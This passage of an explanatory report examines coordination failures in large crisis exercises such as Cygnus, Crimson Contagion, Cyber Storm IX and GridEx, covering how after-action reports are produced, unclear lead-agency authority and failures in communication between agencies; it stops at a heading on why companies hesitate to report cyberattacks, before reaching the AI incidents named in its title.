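# Coordination failure in large crisis exercises, and how to design exercises for fast AI incidents

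## How large crisis exercises are run and what their reports record

In a crisis exercise, organisers invent an emergency, such as an influenza pandemic or a cyberattack on power companies, and the people who would handle a real one practise their response. Exercises range from an afternoon in a meeting room to several days involving thousands of people in hundreds of organisations. Afterwards the organisers usually write an after-action report on what worked, what failed and what should change. Organisations also write these reports after real emergencies, but national-scale emergencies are rare, so much of what we know about how governments, hospitals and companies respond together comes from exercises.

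Many of the problems in these reports are coordination failures, which arise between organisations even if each is doing its own job. Suppose a pipe bursts in a block of flats. A tenant on the fourth floor rings the managing agent, the agent calls out a plumber, and the caretaker goes down to the basement with the keys. Everyone acts promptly, but there is a failure of authority because the plumber will not shut off the water to the whole building without permission, and nobody knows who can give it. There is a failure of communication when the agent emails the owner, who is asleep but would have woken for a telephone call. There is also a failure of situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The plumber is still looking for a leak on the fourth floor, while the caretaker can see water running towards the electrical cupboard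 on the ground floor.

At national scale, deciding who may shut off the water means deciding which department is the lead agency, the body formally charged with directing the response of several organisations. The answer is rarely as clear as it is for a burst pipe. People who do not know who is in charge also do not know whom to report to, so unclear authority soon leaves everyone short of information.

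### From objectives to corrective actions

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maintains the method that large American exercises generally follow. Its *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) describes the method from the first planning meeting to the last correction made after the exercise. The programme was still active in 2026, when the US government invited public comment on its documentation through the Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

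Planners begin by setting objectives. FEMA asks for objectives that are specific, measurable and time-bound. In its example, the staff of a fictional Central City should issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing of it, and an evaluator can easily check whether they did. The big national exercises tend to set looser objectives. Cyber Storm is the national cyberattack exercise of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The objectives in CISA's *Cyber Storm IX* (2024) include examining roles and responsibilities and assessing information sharing, with no threshold for either. Objectives like these are hard to fail, which matters when the organisers judge the result.

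The planners next write the scenario, the storyline that the players respond to. In Cyber Storm IX, a fictitious group called the NS9 Snakes broke into badly configured cloud services, with food and agriculture companies as the main victims. Planners divide the storyline into injects, which are pieces of simulated news, data or requests that they send to the players. They put these in a timed list, which FEMA calls the Master Scenario Events List. For each inject, they set the time, the supposed sender, the recipient and the action they expect in return. They also keep some injects in reserve in case the players do not act as expected.

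Large exercises take a long time to plan. CISA spent about 18 months planning Cyber Storm IX and held five large meetings, from a concept meeting in December 2022 to a final one in March 2024. About 250 people from government, companies and partner countries attended the meeting on the list of scenario events.

A control cell runs the exercise during play. Its members release the injects and stand in for people and organizations not taking part, so a player who calls an absent supplier or ministry reaches someone in the control cell. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) divided this work in Crimson Contagion, its 2019 influenza exercise. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), a master control cell in Washington oversaw the play while a separate simulation cell impersonated absent states, departments and companies. In Cyber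 Storm IX, the control cell worked from CISA's headquarters in Virginia while players took part from their usual workplaces around the world. Evaluators watch the players and record what they do and decide.

As soon as play ends, the players meet for a debrief, called a "hotwash", and say what they thought went well or badly. FEMA recommends another debrief for the controllers and evaluators, who have seen things that the players could not. The evaluation team then drafts the after-action report from these accounts and its own logs and questionnaires. CISA and HHS each took about five months to do this.

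The process should end in a list of corrective actions, which are specific repairs that each follow from a finding and have an owner and a deadline. FEMA expects organisations to track each one until they have resolved it. The closing table in CISA's public report lists several recommendations for each finding, but it addresses most of them to broad groups such as cloud customers or "the federal government", and gives no dates. CISA may well keep a stricter list internally.

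### What each format can test

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants say what they would do in a scenario. It costs little and can test whether people understand the plan and one another's jobs. Dausey, Buehler and Lurie (2007), in *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness*, reported on 31 tabletops that they ran with state and local health departments in 13 US states between 2003 and 2006. The sessions lasted from two to eight hours, had between 5 and 44 participants, and typically opened with a report of one or a few cases of disease. Most departments had some plan for extra hospital capacity, but in most instances discussion alone, with only modest questioning, showed that the plan was inadequate. One participant had the tents and beds but not the people to staff them.

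A discussion cannot show how long an action takes or whether it works. For example, a player can say "I would call the state laboratory" without discovering that the phone number is out of date.

In a functional exercise, staff operate their real coordination centres and procedures against simulated events, without moving people or equipment in the field. Requests travel through the actual channels, so players can lose them, delay them or send them to the wrong desk. More than 35 operations centres opened for Crimson Contagion, which was a functional exercise. Functional exercises are the natural format for studying coordination failure, since most coordination between large organisations happens in such centres.

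A full-scale exercise also includes field operations, in which crews, vehicles and supplies move in real time and actors may play the casualties. Only this format tests whether an order from headquarters has any effect on the ground. It is also the most expensive format and carries physical risks, and it is arguably not worth the expense for studying which headquarters should be giving the order.

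Organisers often run the formats in sequence. Before Crimson Contagion's four-day main exercise in August 2019, HHS held an internal tabletop in January, another with Chicago and Illinois in April, and a seminar for federal and state participants in May. CISA likewise ran three seminars and three tabletops before Cyber Storm IX. Many players in the main exercises had therefore spent months thinking about the problem. HHS and CISA still recorded confusion, and an unprepared system would probably produce more of it.

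### Five exercises and who reported on them

Three of the largest recent exercises and series concern pandemics. Cygnus tested the British response to severe influenza in October 2016. *Annex A* (2020), a summary by the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), lists the participants as the department itself, 12 other departments, the health service, local public services and several prisons. Crimson Contagion tested American authorities on a similar problem three years later. Pegasus, held in Britain in autumn 2025, used an invented enterovirus and spent one day each on the emergence, containment and mitigation of the disease. The health minister Ashley Dalton (2025) called it the largest simulation of a pandemic in UK history. A government minister told the House of Lords that a further phase, on recovery, would follow in summer 2026 (Hansard, 2026).

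CISA has run the Cyber Storm exercises regularly since 2006. GridEx, which simulates attacks on the North American electricity grid, has taken place every two years since 2011, according to SANS's *GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page*. Its organiser is the information-sharing centre of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the body that oversees the grid's reliability. NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience* gives more than 15,000 participants from about 250 organisations for the 2023 round. The number of organisations grew by 48 per cent in the 2025 round (American Public Power Association, 2025), and NERC released its lessons-learned report the following March (American Public Power Association, 2026).

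| Exercise | Date | Format | Scale | Author of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus (UK) | 18–20 October 2016 | Command-post exercise: headquarters staff, no field units | More than 950 people | Public Health England, for DHSC |
| Crimson Contagion (US) | 13–16 August 2019 | Functional | 19 federal bodies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and coalition regions, 87 hospitals | HHS |
| Cyber Storm IX (US and 11 partner nations) | April 2024, three days | Functional | More than 2,200 people, more than 200 organisations | CISA |
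| GridEx VIII (North America) | 18–20 November 2025 | Two days of play at many sites, then a tabletop for executives | More than 370 organisations | NERC |
| Pegasus (UK) | 18 September, 9 October and 30 October 2025 | Simulation in phases | Every government department, the devolved governments, thousands of people | UK government; due winter 2026 |

### How far to trust the reports

In each case in the table, the report is written by the body that organised the exercise or one closely tied to it, which is a problem (see the last column). Public Health England took part in Cygnus and also wrote the report on it for the health department. Robert Kadlec, the senior HHS official who was exercise director for Crimson Contagion, signed the opening letter of its report, in which he wrote that the participants' collaboration "demonstrated a national commitment to excellence".

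Agencies have a reason to go easy on themselves when they report on their own exercises, and sometimes they do. CISA, for example, put a page of "key achievements" ahead of its findings. HHS was fairly critical of itself, recording that its own divisions had at times given healthcare companies inconsistent and inaccurate guidance. Any bias in its report is in the headline findings, which were that HHS lacked the legal powers and the money to lead a pandemic response and would need more than $10 billion in new funding at once. These findings may well be right, but almost any department would be glad to reach them, so they deserve somewhat less weight than the admission about bad guidance, which did not benefit HHS.

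When organisers report a failure that reflects badly on them, that is decent evidence that it occurred. A report that mentions no failure is much weaker evidence that things went well, partly because no exercise covers everything. Play in Crimson Contagion began 47 days after the scenario's first American case, when the health secretary had already declared an emergency, so the exercise could not show how well anyone would have handled the first seven weeks. DHSC says explicitly that Cygnus was not designed to consider other kinds of pandemic or to identify ways of preventing widespread transmission.

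Report writers also have reasons to keep quiet about failures that did appear. In *Getting the most from after action reviews to improve global health security*, Stoto, Nelson and colleagues (2019) draw on the research literature and on their own 15 years of conducting and studying such reviews, mostly of real events in the United States. They say that liability, politics, national security and cultural sensitivities discourage candour, and that even willing writers produce shallow reports when they lack staff time and analytical skill. Their best evidence on blame is a study of aviation near-misses, in which pilots thought less about how things might have gone differently when they believed that someone would hold them accountable.

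Many reports are published late or never. HHS restricted its Crimson Contagion report to people with a need to know and told them to keep unattended copies in a locked container. It released the 73-page report in September 2020, months into a real pandemic, in response to a freedom-of-information request made that May. The UK health department did not originally intend to publish the Cygnus report either, and the version it put online has redactions. Secrecy may have allowed some frankness. The restricted HHS report names the offices that confused one another, while the CISA report, which was cleared for unrestricted circulation, mostly refers to "stakeholders". Two reports are too few to establish a pattern, however, and nobody outside government can count the unpublished ones, so outsiders cannot tell whether the public ones are typical.

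British practice, at least, is moving towards openness. The public inquiry into Covid-19 recommended holding a UK-wide pandemic exercise at least every three years (Scottish Government, 2026). It also recommended publishing the findings and lessons of civil emergency exercises, which the UK government took up in its response. In its *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, the government promises to publish the full Pegasus findings in winter 2026.

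Even the published reports are hard to compare. Stoto and colleagues cite an analysis of reports on the 2009 influenza pandemic and three hurricanes, all from one federal repository. Many themes recurred, but the reports used inconsistent names and definitions for the capabilities being judged, so the number that mention "communication" depends on vocabulary as well as performance. Another analysis, of 24 reports, found that their methods varied widely and fell far short of the standards that researchers recommend. Dausey and colleagues had the impression that health departments got better over the years of their study, but they had tested no department twice, and they concluded that the field still lacked reliable measures of performance.

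Stoto and colleagues knew of no systematic research on the effect of these reviews in public health emergencies. They summarise a synthesis of 46 studies, which found that debriefs raised performance by about 25 per cent on average over control groups. But the synthesis covered individuals and teams, on measures such as performance in simulators and appraisal ratings, and its findings may not carry over to a department that will not face another pandemic for a decade.

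They are more confident about what makes a review informative, though here they rely mainly on experience and professional consensus. Reviewers should hear everyone who had a part in the response, allow time for reflection after the first debrief, and keep asking why something happened until they reach a cause that someone can fix. A 2008 salmonella outbreak in Alamosa County, Colorado, shows the difference this can make. A laboratory identified the bacterium quickly, but officials took 12 days to trace it to the city's water supply. The lesson from their initial hotwash was to repair infrastructure, which did not address the causes of the delay. Those causes came out only at a later meeting, where a neutral facilitator brought the different responders together. They included poor communication between the health authorities and the agency responsible for the drinking water, and the lesson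 became to repair that relationship.

Large exercise reports rarely explain why the failures they record happened. The evaluators of Crimson Contagion compared the players' decisions with existing plans, policies and procedures, and looked for gaps. This is a sound way to find where players departed from a plan or where the plan was inadequate. It produces findings such as "participants lacked clarity" about someone's role, but does not explain why they still lacked it after seven months of preparatory events.

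## Authority: who leads and who can give orders

The Crimson Contagion report explains the confusion over who was in charge better than most reports do. HHS traced much of it to particular laws, directives and plans. Being in charge requires several separate powers, and HHS had only some of them.

A law or directive can name an organisation as the lead agency without obliging anyone else to help, so the organisation also needs the power to assign tasks to others. It needs money for its own purchases and to repay the departments that assist it. It also needs legal permission for whatever it wants done, because ordinary laws, such as those on hospital licensing, stay in force during an emergency unless someone suspends them. In the block of flats, the lease might name the managing agent as the person in charge of emergencies, but the agent could still have no way to make the lift engineer come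 out, no budget for a plumber at night rates and no right to enter a locked flat.

In an American hurricane, FEMA usually has all of these powers at once. When the President declares a major disaster under the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster relief, FEMA can draw on a standing Disaster Relief Fund. It uses the fund for "mission assignments", in which it instructs another department to do a job and pays for it. Officials get plenty of practice at this because hurricanes and wildfires are frequent. HHS designed the Crimson Contagion series to examine what happens when FEMA is not the lead agency.

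### A lead agency without the means to lead

HHS's claim to lead rested on Presidential Policy Directive 44, issued in November 2016, which allows a department other than the usual one to direct the response to an unusual threat. Two federal plans, from 2017 and 2018, gave HHS the lead in an influenza pandemic, with FEMA coordinating support. Senior officials confirmed this at a 90-minute tabletop before the main exercise, and it was confirmed again at the May 2019 seminar.

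An older directive, Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5 from 2003, instead gives the lead to the Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes FEMA, and nobody had resolved the conflict. On the third day of play, the White House National Security Council called a "snap" virtual meeting, which 24 of the 29 invited departments and agencies attended. Participants were still uncertain whether HHS or FEMA was the lead agency, and whether their tasks would arrive as FEMA mission assignments or by some other route, such as an agreement with HHS.

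Even officials who accepted HHS as the leader disagreed about what it was leading. Some thought it led the whole response, while others thought it led the medical side and FEMA led "consequence management", meaning the effects on everything else. The players split the lead between the two agencies, but the plans did not set out how the government should be organised when HHS led. Several states wanted to match their own teams to the federal ones but had no federal model to follow. Many relied instead on the federal health staff they already knew.

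Suppose everyone had agreed that HHS led everything. It would still have needed other departments to do things for it, and Directive 44 gave it no mechanism to assign them work or fund it. The available laws did not fill the gap:

| Law | What it offered | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service Act | Leadership of the federal medical response | Little power over departments outside health, and none over military assets |
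| Economy Act | HHS may ask other agencies for help and reimburse them | No ready money to reimburse them; HHS cannot request anything it has no authority to do or buy itself |
| National Emergencies Act | The President may declare an emergency | Relies on powers in other laws and adds none for HHS |
| Defense Production Act | Ways to speed up supplies from industry | Players were unsure how to use it to compel or influence companies |
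| Stafford Act | Access to the Disaster Relief Fund | Doubt over whether a pandemic qualified |

HHS's lack of money therefore also limited its power over other departments. It could buy their help under the Economy Act, but it would first have to ask Congress for the funds, which HHS said can take upwards of two months. Participants in the snap meeting put the cost of manufacturing vaccines alone at $6.2 billion. A Public Health Emergency Fund existed, but Congress had rarely put money into it.

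HHS concluded that disaster money under the Stafford Act, the apparent way around this, was "likely not available". The Act's definition of an "emergency" is broad and could cover a pandemic, but its definition of a "major disaster" is narrower and does not mention one. HHS found only two precedents for disease control, both emergency declarations made in 2000 when West Nile virus reached New York and New Jersey. A state's governor normally has to request a declaration, so HHS expected any help to come state by state. It also doubted that the disaster fund could pay for things that Congress usually finances through HHS's own budget, such as vaccines.

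HHS was too pessimistic about the declarations. In March 2020 President Trump declared a nationwide emergency for Covid-19 under the same act, and by mid-April he had approved a major disaster declaration for every state. Some of the trouble in August 2019 therefore came from doubt about powers that the government did have. During an emergency, doubt about a power can delay people almost as much as not having it, because a careful lawyer will advise waiting in either case. But a missing power requires legislation, while a written legal opinion prepared in advance may be enough to resolve doubt about an existing one.

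The states ran into a smaller version of the same problem. Illinois and Chicago asked for permission to spend their existing federal preparedness grants on the response. HHS and its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) agreed orally to lift the restrictions for 30 days. Nobody disputed their authority to do so, but they did not put the approval in writing, and without that the recipients could use the money only for its original purpose. Colorado asked for guidance on the same kind of grant and never received it.

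People in the federal departments were often unsure of their own colleagues' jobs. FEMA had a defined role in the pandemic plans, but other parts of the Department of Homeland Security, such as the border and airport security agencies, had a vague role or none. The agencies responsible for security in an emergency asked HHS what missions to expect but did not get enough detail to plan with. It was also unclear who could tell federal employees to work from home. Participants assumed, but did not confirm during the exercise, that a proposal would start with HHS's continuity staff and pass through a departmental leadership group, the health secretary and the White House before the government's personnel office announced it.

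As the previous section noted, HHS had an interest in finding that it needed more power and money. But the conflict between the two directives is better supported than the estimate of what HHS should receive, because anyone can read the directives and see the conflict.

### Cygnus: a sound structure and too many plans

British players had met a different version of the problem three years earlier in Exercise Cygnus, where big decisions went to COBR, the government's crisis committee, which met four times. Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) judged that the country's command and emergency structures were a sound basis for responding to pandemic influenza, but that the plans, policies and capability beneath them would not cope with a severe pandemic.

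Their first recommendation was a pandemic "concept of operations", a document describing what each organisation does in the response and how the organisations work together. The existing arrangements were spread across a 2011 strategy, at least eight documents published alongside it and much other guidance. Some of the plans and organisations named in the strategy no longer existed. Some organisations had no written plan and relied on staff's fading memories of the 2009 influenza pandemic. One participant complained that "there are too many plans" and that nobody could be sure whether they contradicted one another.

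The effect of this is clearest in the hardest decision of the exercise, whether to use population-based triage. This means rationing treatment when hospitals no longer have the staff and supplies for normal care, with priority for patients who are likely to benefit. The players decided on the first day to consider it. Afterwards, Public Health England still listed as unresolved who would make the decision, what would trigger it, and whether it belonged at national or local level. American players had the same problem in Crimson Contagion. On the first day, HHS's regional office asked on behalf of the New England states how to put "crisis standards of care" into effect, and it still had no answer when the exercise ended. Neither country had settled who would give this order, probably the gravest in a pandemic, or how they would give it.

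Cygnus also revealed a dispute over who had to agree to a decision. The devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland felt left out because Public Health England appeared to them to have released the national stockpile of the antiviral drug Relenza without fully consulting them. The dispute arose partly from how the exercise was planned. For logistical reasons, the planners had dropped the meetings of the four health ministers that established practice called for, and they had failed to invite the devolved governments to the health bodies' preparatory meetings. In a real pandemic, those meetings might have prevented the dispute. The participants who complained were still right that the UK-wide process needed to be clarified and written down.

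For the second recommendation, Public Health England proposed preparing "legislative easements", temporary changes to the law that the government could quickly adapt to the actual emergency. During the exercise, departments had listed legal restrictions that would hinder them, and found many whose removal would help significantly. With the easements already drafted, much of the legal argument would happen before the crisis. According to DHSC, the government accepted all the recommendations.

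Authority to give orders does not help if the people receiving them have nothing to spare. Participants in the COBR discussions in Cygnus expected the armed forces to provide many kinds of support, including medical staff, field hospitals, drivers, cover for absent prison officers and help with public order. Public Health England pointed out that soldiers living at close quarters would be falling ill too. It suggested looking for other providers, such as private contractors and voluntary agencies.

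### Dividing the lead on purpose

The US government divides leadership of cyber response deliberately, whereas nobody intended the confusion between HHS and FEMA. Under Presidential Policy Directive 41, from 2016, and its accompanying response plan, the Department of Homeland Security leads "asset response" (technical help for the victim), the FBI leads "threat response" (which covers the criminal investigation), and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence. The reasoning is that no single agency has all the necessary authority and expertise. If officials class an incident as "significant", roughly meaning that it is likely to do demonstrable harm to the country, they form a group to coordinate the agencies.

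Ihme, Boling and colleagues (2025), in *Who Is in Charge of Cyber Incidence Response in the Homeland?*, examined how this worked in three major attacks:

| Attack | Classed as "significant"? | Who led the federal response |
|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds: Russian espionage through software updates, discovered in late 2020 | Yes | No lead agency at first; a White House adviser from mid-February 2021 |
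| Colonial Pipeline: ransomware that halted a major fuel pipeline, May 2021 | No | Department of Energy |
| Change Healthcare: ransomware that disrupted medical payments, February 2024 | No | No clear lead; HHS coordinated with the FBI and CISA |

They want one consistent lead agency for cyber incidents of any size, so that nobody has to decide during an attack who leads. Their objection to the "significant" threshold is sound. Congressional researchers concluded that CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, probably lacked the information to classify the Change Healthcare attack. The government was waiting for that information before forming the group best placed to collect it.

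The three cases are weaker evidence that divided leadership caused the damage. The SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for about nine months, a failure of detection that came before there was any response to lead. Colonial Pipeline had hired a private security firm and declined CISA's technical help, as it was entitled to, and it could have refused help from a single lead agency just as easily. The White House's choice of the Department of Energy to lead the response departed from the directive and puzzled members of Congress. But the public's immediate problem was a fuel shortage, and the pipeline restarted five days after the shutdown.

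The aftermath of SolarWinds better supports Ihme and colleagues. The National Security Council stood the coordination group down in April 2021, after which no federal body coordinated the response. A month later, most federal agencies still had not filed the legally required reports on how the attack had affected them. A permanent lead agency might have pressed them for the reports, though it would have needed persistence more than the power to give orders.

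The government has so far kept the division. CISA's *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft that was open for public comment until February 2025, still lists asset response, threat response and intelligence as three of four separate lines of effort.

### One commander, or decisions delegated in advance

The obvious remedy is to put one person or body in command of everything. Players in the snap meeting would then have known whose orders to expect. When several departments want the same soldiers, whoever is in command can decide which department gets them, and the public knows afterwards whom to hold responsible.

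The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) makes a strong case for moving in this direction. It found that responsibilities for pandemic preparedness were duplicated, diffuse and "delegated too far from ministers and senior officials". Emma Reed, an official whose job included pandemic preparedness, testified that nobody had discussed quarantine or contact tracing with her. When responsibility is this diffuse, important tasks can be missed, and senior leaders may not notice.

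The health department was the lead department for pandemics, but a pandemic also affects schools, borders, prisons and the economy. Michael Gove, a former Cabinet Office minister, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that "too much was asked" of the department early on, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. In practice, the Prime Minister's office and the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, took over coordination. Other departments accept direction from the Cabinet Office because it has the Prime Minister's authority behind it. The inquiry therefore recommended abolishing the lead-department model for "whole-system" emergencies, which involve every part of government, and putting the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them.

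Ministers declined to abolish the model, as reported in Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*. They agreed that the centre should lead in a pandemic, but wanted it to do so alongside the lead department. The government argued in a statement to Parliament that the model still had value in smaller emergencies (Parallel Parliament, 2025). By June 2025, the UK government (2025) was reporting that the Cabinet Office "co-leads" each whole-system risk.

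Co-leadership sounds like the arrangement that confused players in Crimson Contagion, with one lead for the health problem and another for everything else. It could work if the written plans specify who decides what. The UK government has updated its crisis doctrine, the Amber Book, which now recommends two Cabinet committees by default, one for strategy and one for operations. The government has also worked on plans for particular risks that set out how decisions are made. The findings from Pegasus, which took place a few months after the update, should give some idea of whether people understood the doctrine and plans.

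A single commander would still face limits that no plan can remove. An American president cannot simply order a state governor to close schools, and British ministers have to work with devolved governments that run their own health services. Crimson Contagion came close to testing what happens within those limits when the government names a leader and does little else. HHS was the named leader, but other departments did not know how its requests would reach them.

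More power would have helped HHS with tasking and funding, but it might also have left more questions unanswered. FEMA repeatedly asked HHS for guidance on matters beyond health, and on what support it should ask other departments to provide. Many of these questions were still unanswered when the exercise ended, because answering them took someone who understood both influenza and its knock-on effects. A commander with authority over everything would get even more questions, with no more people able to answer them.

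The alternative is to decide in advance which decisions senior leaders should make and let other people make the rest without asking. Erin Sutton describes an attempt at this in Domestic Preparedness' *Communication and Decision-Making During COVID*. She was second in command of Virginia's emergency management department in January 2021, when the state's vaccine rollout was going badly. Officials had been making decisions in corridors, and one leader could approve something that another had just rejected. Without changing its chains of command, the state set up a policy group, defined which decisions needed the group's attention and left the others to subordinates, with clear limits. Anyone who wanted a decision from the group had to submit a short form with the background, the options, their risks and a recommendation.

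Virginia rose from 49th to 11th among the states for vaccine distribution. Ranking against other states at least allows for the growth in national supply, which helped them all. Sutton was there and gives a plausible account, but it is weak evidence for the effect of delegation in particular. The state changed several things at once, including a daily meeting for all the main organisations, and Sutton now works for a consultancy that advises governments on emergency management. Virginia also delegated decisions within a hierarchy that could still settle disputes, under a governor whose office had representatives in the policy group.

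Delegation has drawbacks too. In Crimson Contagion, states closed their schools at different times, which confused participants. The Relenza dispute may be another example, since when a body acts quickly on what it believes is its own authority, its neighbours can see this as a failure to consult.

Neither exercise report recommends a single commander for everything. HHS asked for legal powers to lead, direct and fund the response to public health emergencies, but it wanted federal agencies to work under a "unified command", which in American emergency management means that agencies agree on common objectives while each keeps its own authority. HHS and FEMA improvised something similar during the exercise. On the first day they outlined which of their offices would work together, and they later set up a joint coordination group. HHS used the group to set four immediate priorities, including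 distributing the vaccine and finding the minimum staff needed to keep water and power running. The two agencies still finished the exercise uncertain how best to support each other. Public Health England was content with the British command structure and wanted a clear account of everyone's role within it.

Neither exercise compared different arrangements, so the reports are better evidence of what was missing than of what would work best. They are most consistent with combining one body that can settle disputes and spend money immediately with a written list of decisions that others may make without asking it. For population-based triage, the list would name the person who decides, the level of hospital overload that triggers the decision, the law that protects the staff who carry it out, and who can reverse it. Some of the questions that players sent to higher levels in Crimson Contagion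 still had no answer after four days, so an emergency that allows less time needs more decisions on the list.

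## Communication: how warnings, requests and guidance travel

Deciding in advance who may act helps only if that person receives the news that calls for action. For a message between two organisations to have any effect, they need a working channel. The sender must know which channel to use and whom to address, and must have permission to share the content. The recipient must understand the message, and somebody must then reply or act.

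Finding out where a message failed is useful because failures at different points need very different repairs. For example, a satellite phone doesn't help someone who has the wrong number. Players in Crimson Contagion had trouble at every one of these points, and HHS recorded the problems in some detail.

### Finding the right call and the right desk

Federal agencies held many national conference calls during the exercise, including some standard calls adapted for a pandemic. For instance, FEMA's daily 12:30 video conference became the "Senior Leader Video Teleconference", with FEMA sending the invitations and HHS formally hosting. The two agencies' operations centres published daily call schedules, but these listed little more than titles and times, and several titles were vague or just acronyms. State and federal players struggled to tell which calls to join. State agencies, often short-staffed,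 found it hard to keep up with so many changing calls.

Some people missed calls because the distribution lists were out of date, and others got late invitations and came unprepared. Neither HHS nor the CDC had contact details for many of the state press officers who would handle public information in a pandemic. As a result, many states did not know when the calls for those officers would take place.

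HHS suggests that the exercise may explain part of the confusion over calls, because in a real pandemic the agencies would probably have settled a call schedule by the stage at which play began. That is a fair excuse for the scheduling problems but a weaker one for the missing contact details, which agencies can collect before an emergency.

States also had to work out whom to ask. Players sent the Food and Drug Administration questions that belonged with the Department of Agriculture. Most states turned to their HHS regional emergency coordinator, who often passed technical questions on to the CDC. Most coordinators worried that states relied on them too heavily, since their offices were small and they knew little about some subjects, such as what the national stockpile could provide. States could also question the CDC directly on its regular calls, so they wondered whether to send it written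 requests as well.

Requests for supplies were harder still, because three offices controlled separate pools and tracked them in different systems. The CDC allocated the pre-pandemic vaccine, one HHS division managed the Strategic National Stockpile of medicines and equipment, and another HHS branch controlled everything else. States did not know whether to send a request to the regional coordinator, the CDC or both. A state official should not have to understand this division of labour to request ventilators, even if it made sense in Washington.

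### Permission to pass information on

HHS and its partners produced maps of influenza cases, projections of the epidemic and lists of federal buildings in areas where many people were off work. The regional coordinators could open all of this on an internal website and thought states needed much of it, but they could not tell which documents HHS had cleared for release. States wanted national totals of cases, hospital admissions and deaths, and news of the pandemic in nearby states. Some learned about the national response only from federal officials on the calls. HHS attributes this shortage partly to the exercise itself, in which the CDC did not use all of its normal systems for distributing information.

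Few people outside the CDC knew its policies on using and sharing data, which led to too much sharing in some places and too little in others. Some partners altered the CDC's data without approval and sent sensitive information to people who should not have had it. Others complained that the restrictions prevented them from turning the data into maps and reports for senior leaders. HHS recommended marking each document to show whether staff may release it, which would prevent many of these problems.

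Secrecy matters more in a deliberate attack, because the best warning may come from an intelligence source. Most employees of a hospital or power company have no security clearance, so they cannot receive the warning until an official writes a version that protects the source. Crimson Contagion simulated a natural pandemic, so its players had little reason to practise sharing warnings this way. The White House's snap meeting ran remotely without significant technical trouble, and HHS suggested examining how well the same group could meet online to discuss classified information.

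### Messages that arrive but mislead

Players used "pre-pandemic vaccine", "stockpiled vaccine" and "priming dose" interchangeably for the vaccines that HHS already held. They used three other names for the new vaccine that manufacturers were developing in the scenario. "Stockpile" could mean the Strategic National Stockpile, another federal store or a state's own. Influenza specialists could probably follow this, but many response staff were not specialists.

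States and cities had no standard form for requesting supplies, so they wrote their requests as short essays. Federal staff then had to work out what each request was for, which delayed the supplies. Federal agencies gave out most of their news by telephone and seldom in documents, so states found it hard to check what they had heard.

Even a clear instruction may not work if recipients do not know the reason for it. At the start of the exercise, the CDC confused several state health departments by telling states to delay giving out the seasonal influenza vaccine without explaining the context well. Many clinics and pharmacies would already have received their deliveries by late July, and states expected many of them to keep vaccinating whatever the CDC advised. States also wanted to be able to tell patients that the seasonal vaccine would not protect them against the pandemic strain.

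On regular calls, HHS and the CDC gave healthcare companies useful advice on how to reduce their need for masks and gloves and when they could reuse equipment. But HHS admitted in its report that an HHS information centre had sent companies a document containing errors. Federal players did not know whether there was any process for specialists to check guidance on matters such as vaccine handling before it went out.

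HHS recommended adding a check that would not delay distribution. This is difficult because any check takes time and the specialists are busy in a pandemic. One compromise would be to start by checking statements that could lead to injury if wrong, such as vaccine storage instructions, and release the rest marked as provisional.

Companies may also receive guidance from several agencies and be unable to tell what it means taken together. In one GridEx VIII scenario, drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. According to Utility Dive, participants told NERC that different agencies had issued a "variety of guidance" on which laws applied to detecting drones and what technology a company could legally use, and they wanted the government to consolidate it. Kimberly Mielcarek of NERC told the outlet that utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely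 on the ground, "which is often too late". Clearer guidance would help a guard who sees a drone over a transformer know what she may do, though it would not give utilities the legal power to bring the drone down.

### Requests without answers

Several states in Crimson Contagion sent requests for information that nobody answered during the exercise. The states reminded the recipients directly, and the control staff also intervened, so lost messages are an unlikely explanation.

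Federal offices often failed to acknowledge requests. A state that hears nothing cannot tell whether its request is awaiting a decision or lost, so it reasonably sends the request again. The federal office then has two versions and must find out whether the second replaces the first or adds to it. If the office had already approved part of the first request, the new copy would not reflect that. The stockpile division made this worse by not using its own official system to acknowledge requests. An automatic receipt with a reference number would have given states much less reason to resend them.

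Federal agencies also sent some states duplicate requests, asking for information (for example, about emergency declarations) that the states had already given to another part of the federal government.

When HHS did answer, its reasons were not always clear to the state. One state asked for its full allocation of ventilators and stored vaccine. It expected a sharp rise in cases and wanted the ventilators in place beforehand at hospitals that could operate them. HHS refused because it had assessed conditions in the state differently. The state had not prepared for a refusal, because it believed that it was responsible for judging its own needs and that the supplies were already allocated to it. HHS may have been right to refuse, since in a national shortage a ventilator waiting in one state is unavailable to another. But a state that knows why it was refused can correct a mistaken assumption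 or start looking elsewhere.

A similar disagreement arose over antiviral drugs. The CDC advised against releasing more to the states because it believed there were enough on the market. One jurisdiction expected to run out and found that even generic replacements would cost almost $42 million. HHS attributes part of this confusion to the exercise itself, since nobody had updated MedFinder, the tool that would have shown current antiviral supplies.

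Some information should reach people without their having to ask for it. When the CDC updated its guidance on protective equipment, states had to request the new version. A state that didn't know about the update couldn't request it, and its staff would have kept following the old precautions.

HHS recommended repairs for most of these problems, and unlike the powers it wanted from Congress, the ones below are cheap and need no new law:

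| Where messages failed | Recommended repair |
|---|---|
| Channel | A schedule with the purpose, audience and dial-in details of each call, and complete distribution lists |
| Address | A diagram showing where requests for information should go |
| Permission | Marks showing which documents staff may release |
| Understanding | A standard form for requesting supplies, and a list of commonly misunderstood terms |
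| Answer | Status updates on requests for information, and a published strategy for judging requests for supplies |

However, distribution lists go out of date as people change jobs, so these fixes also need someone to maintain them.

### Why companies hesitate to report cyberattacks

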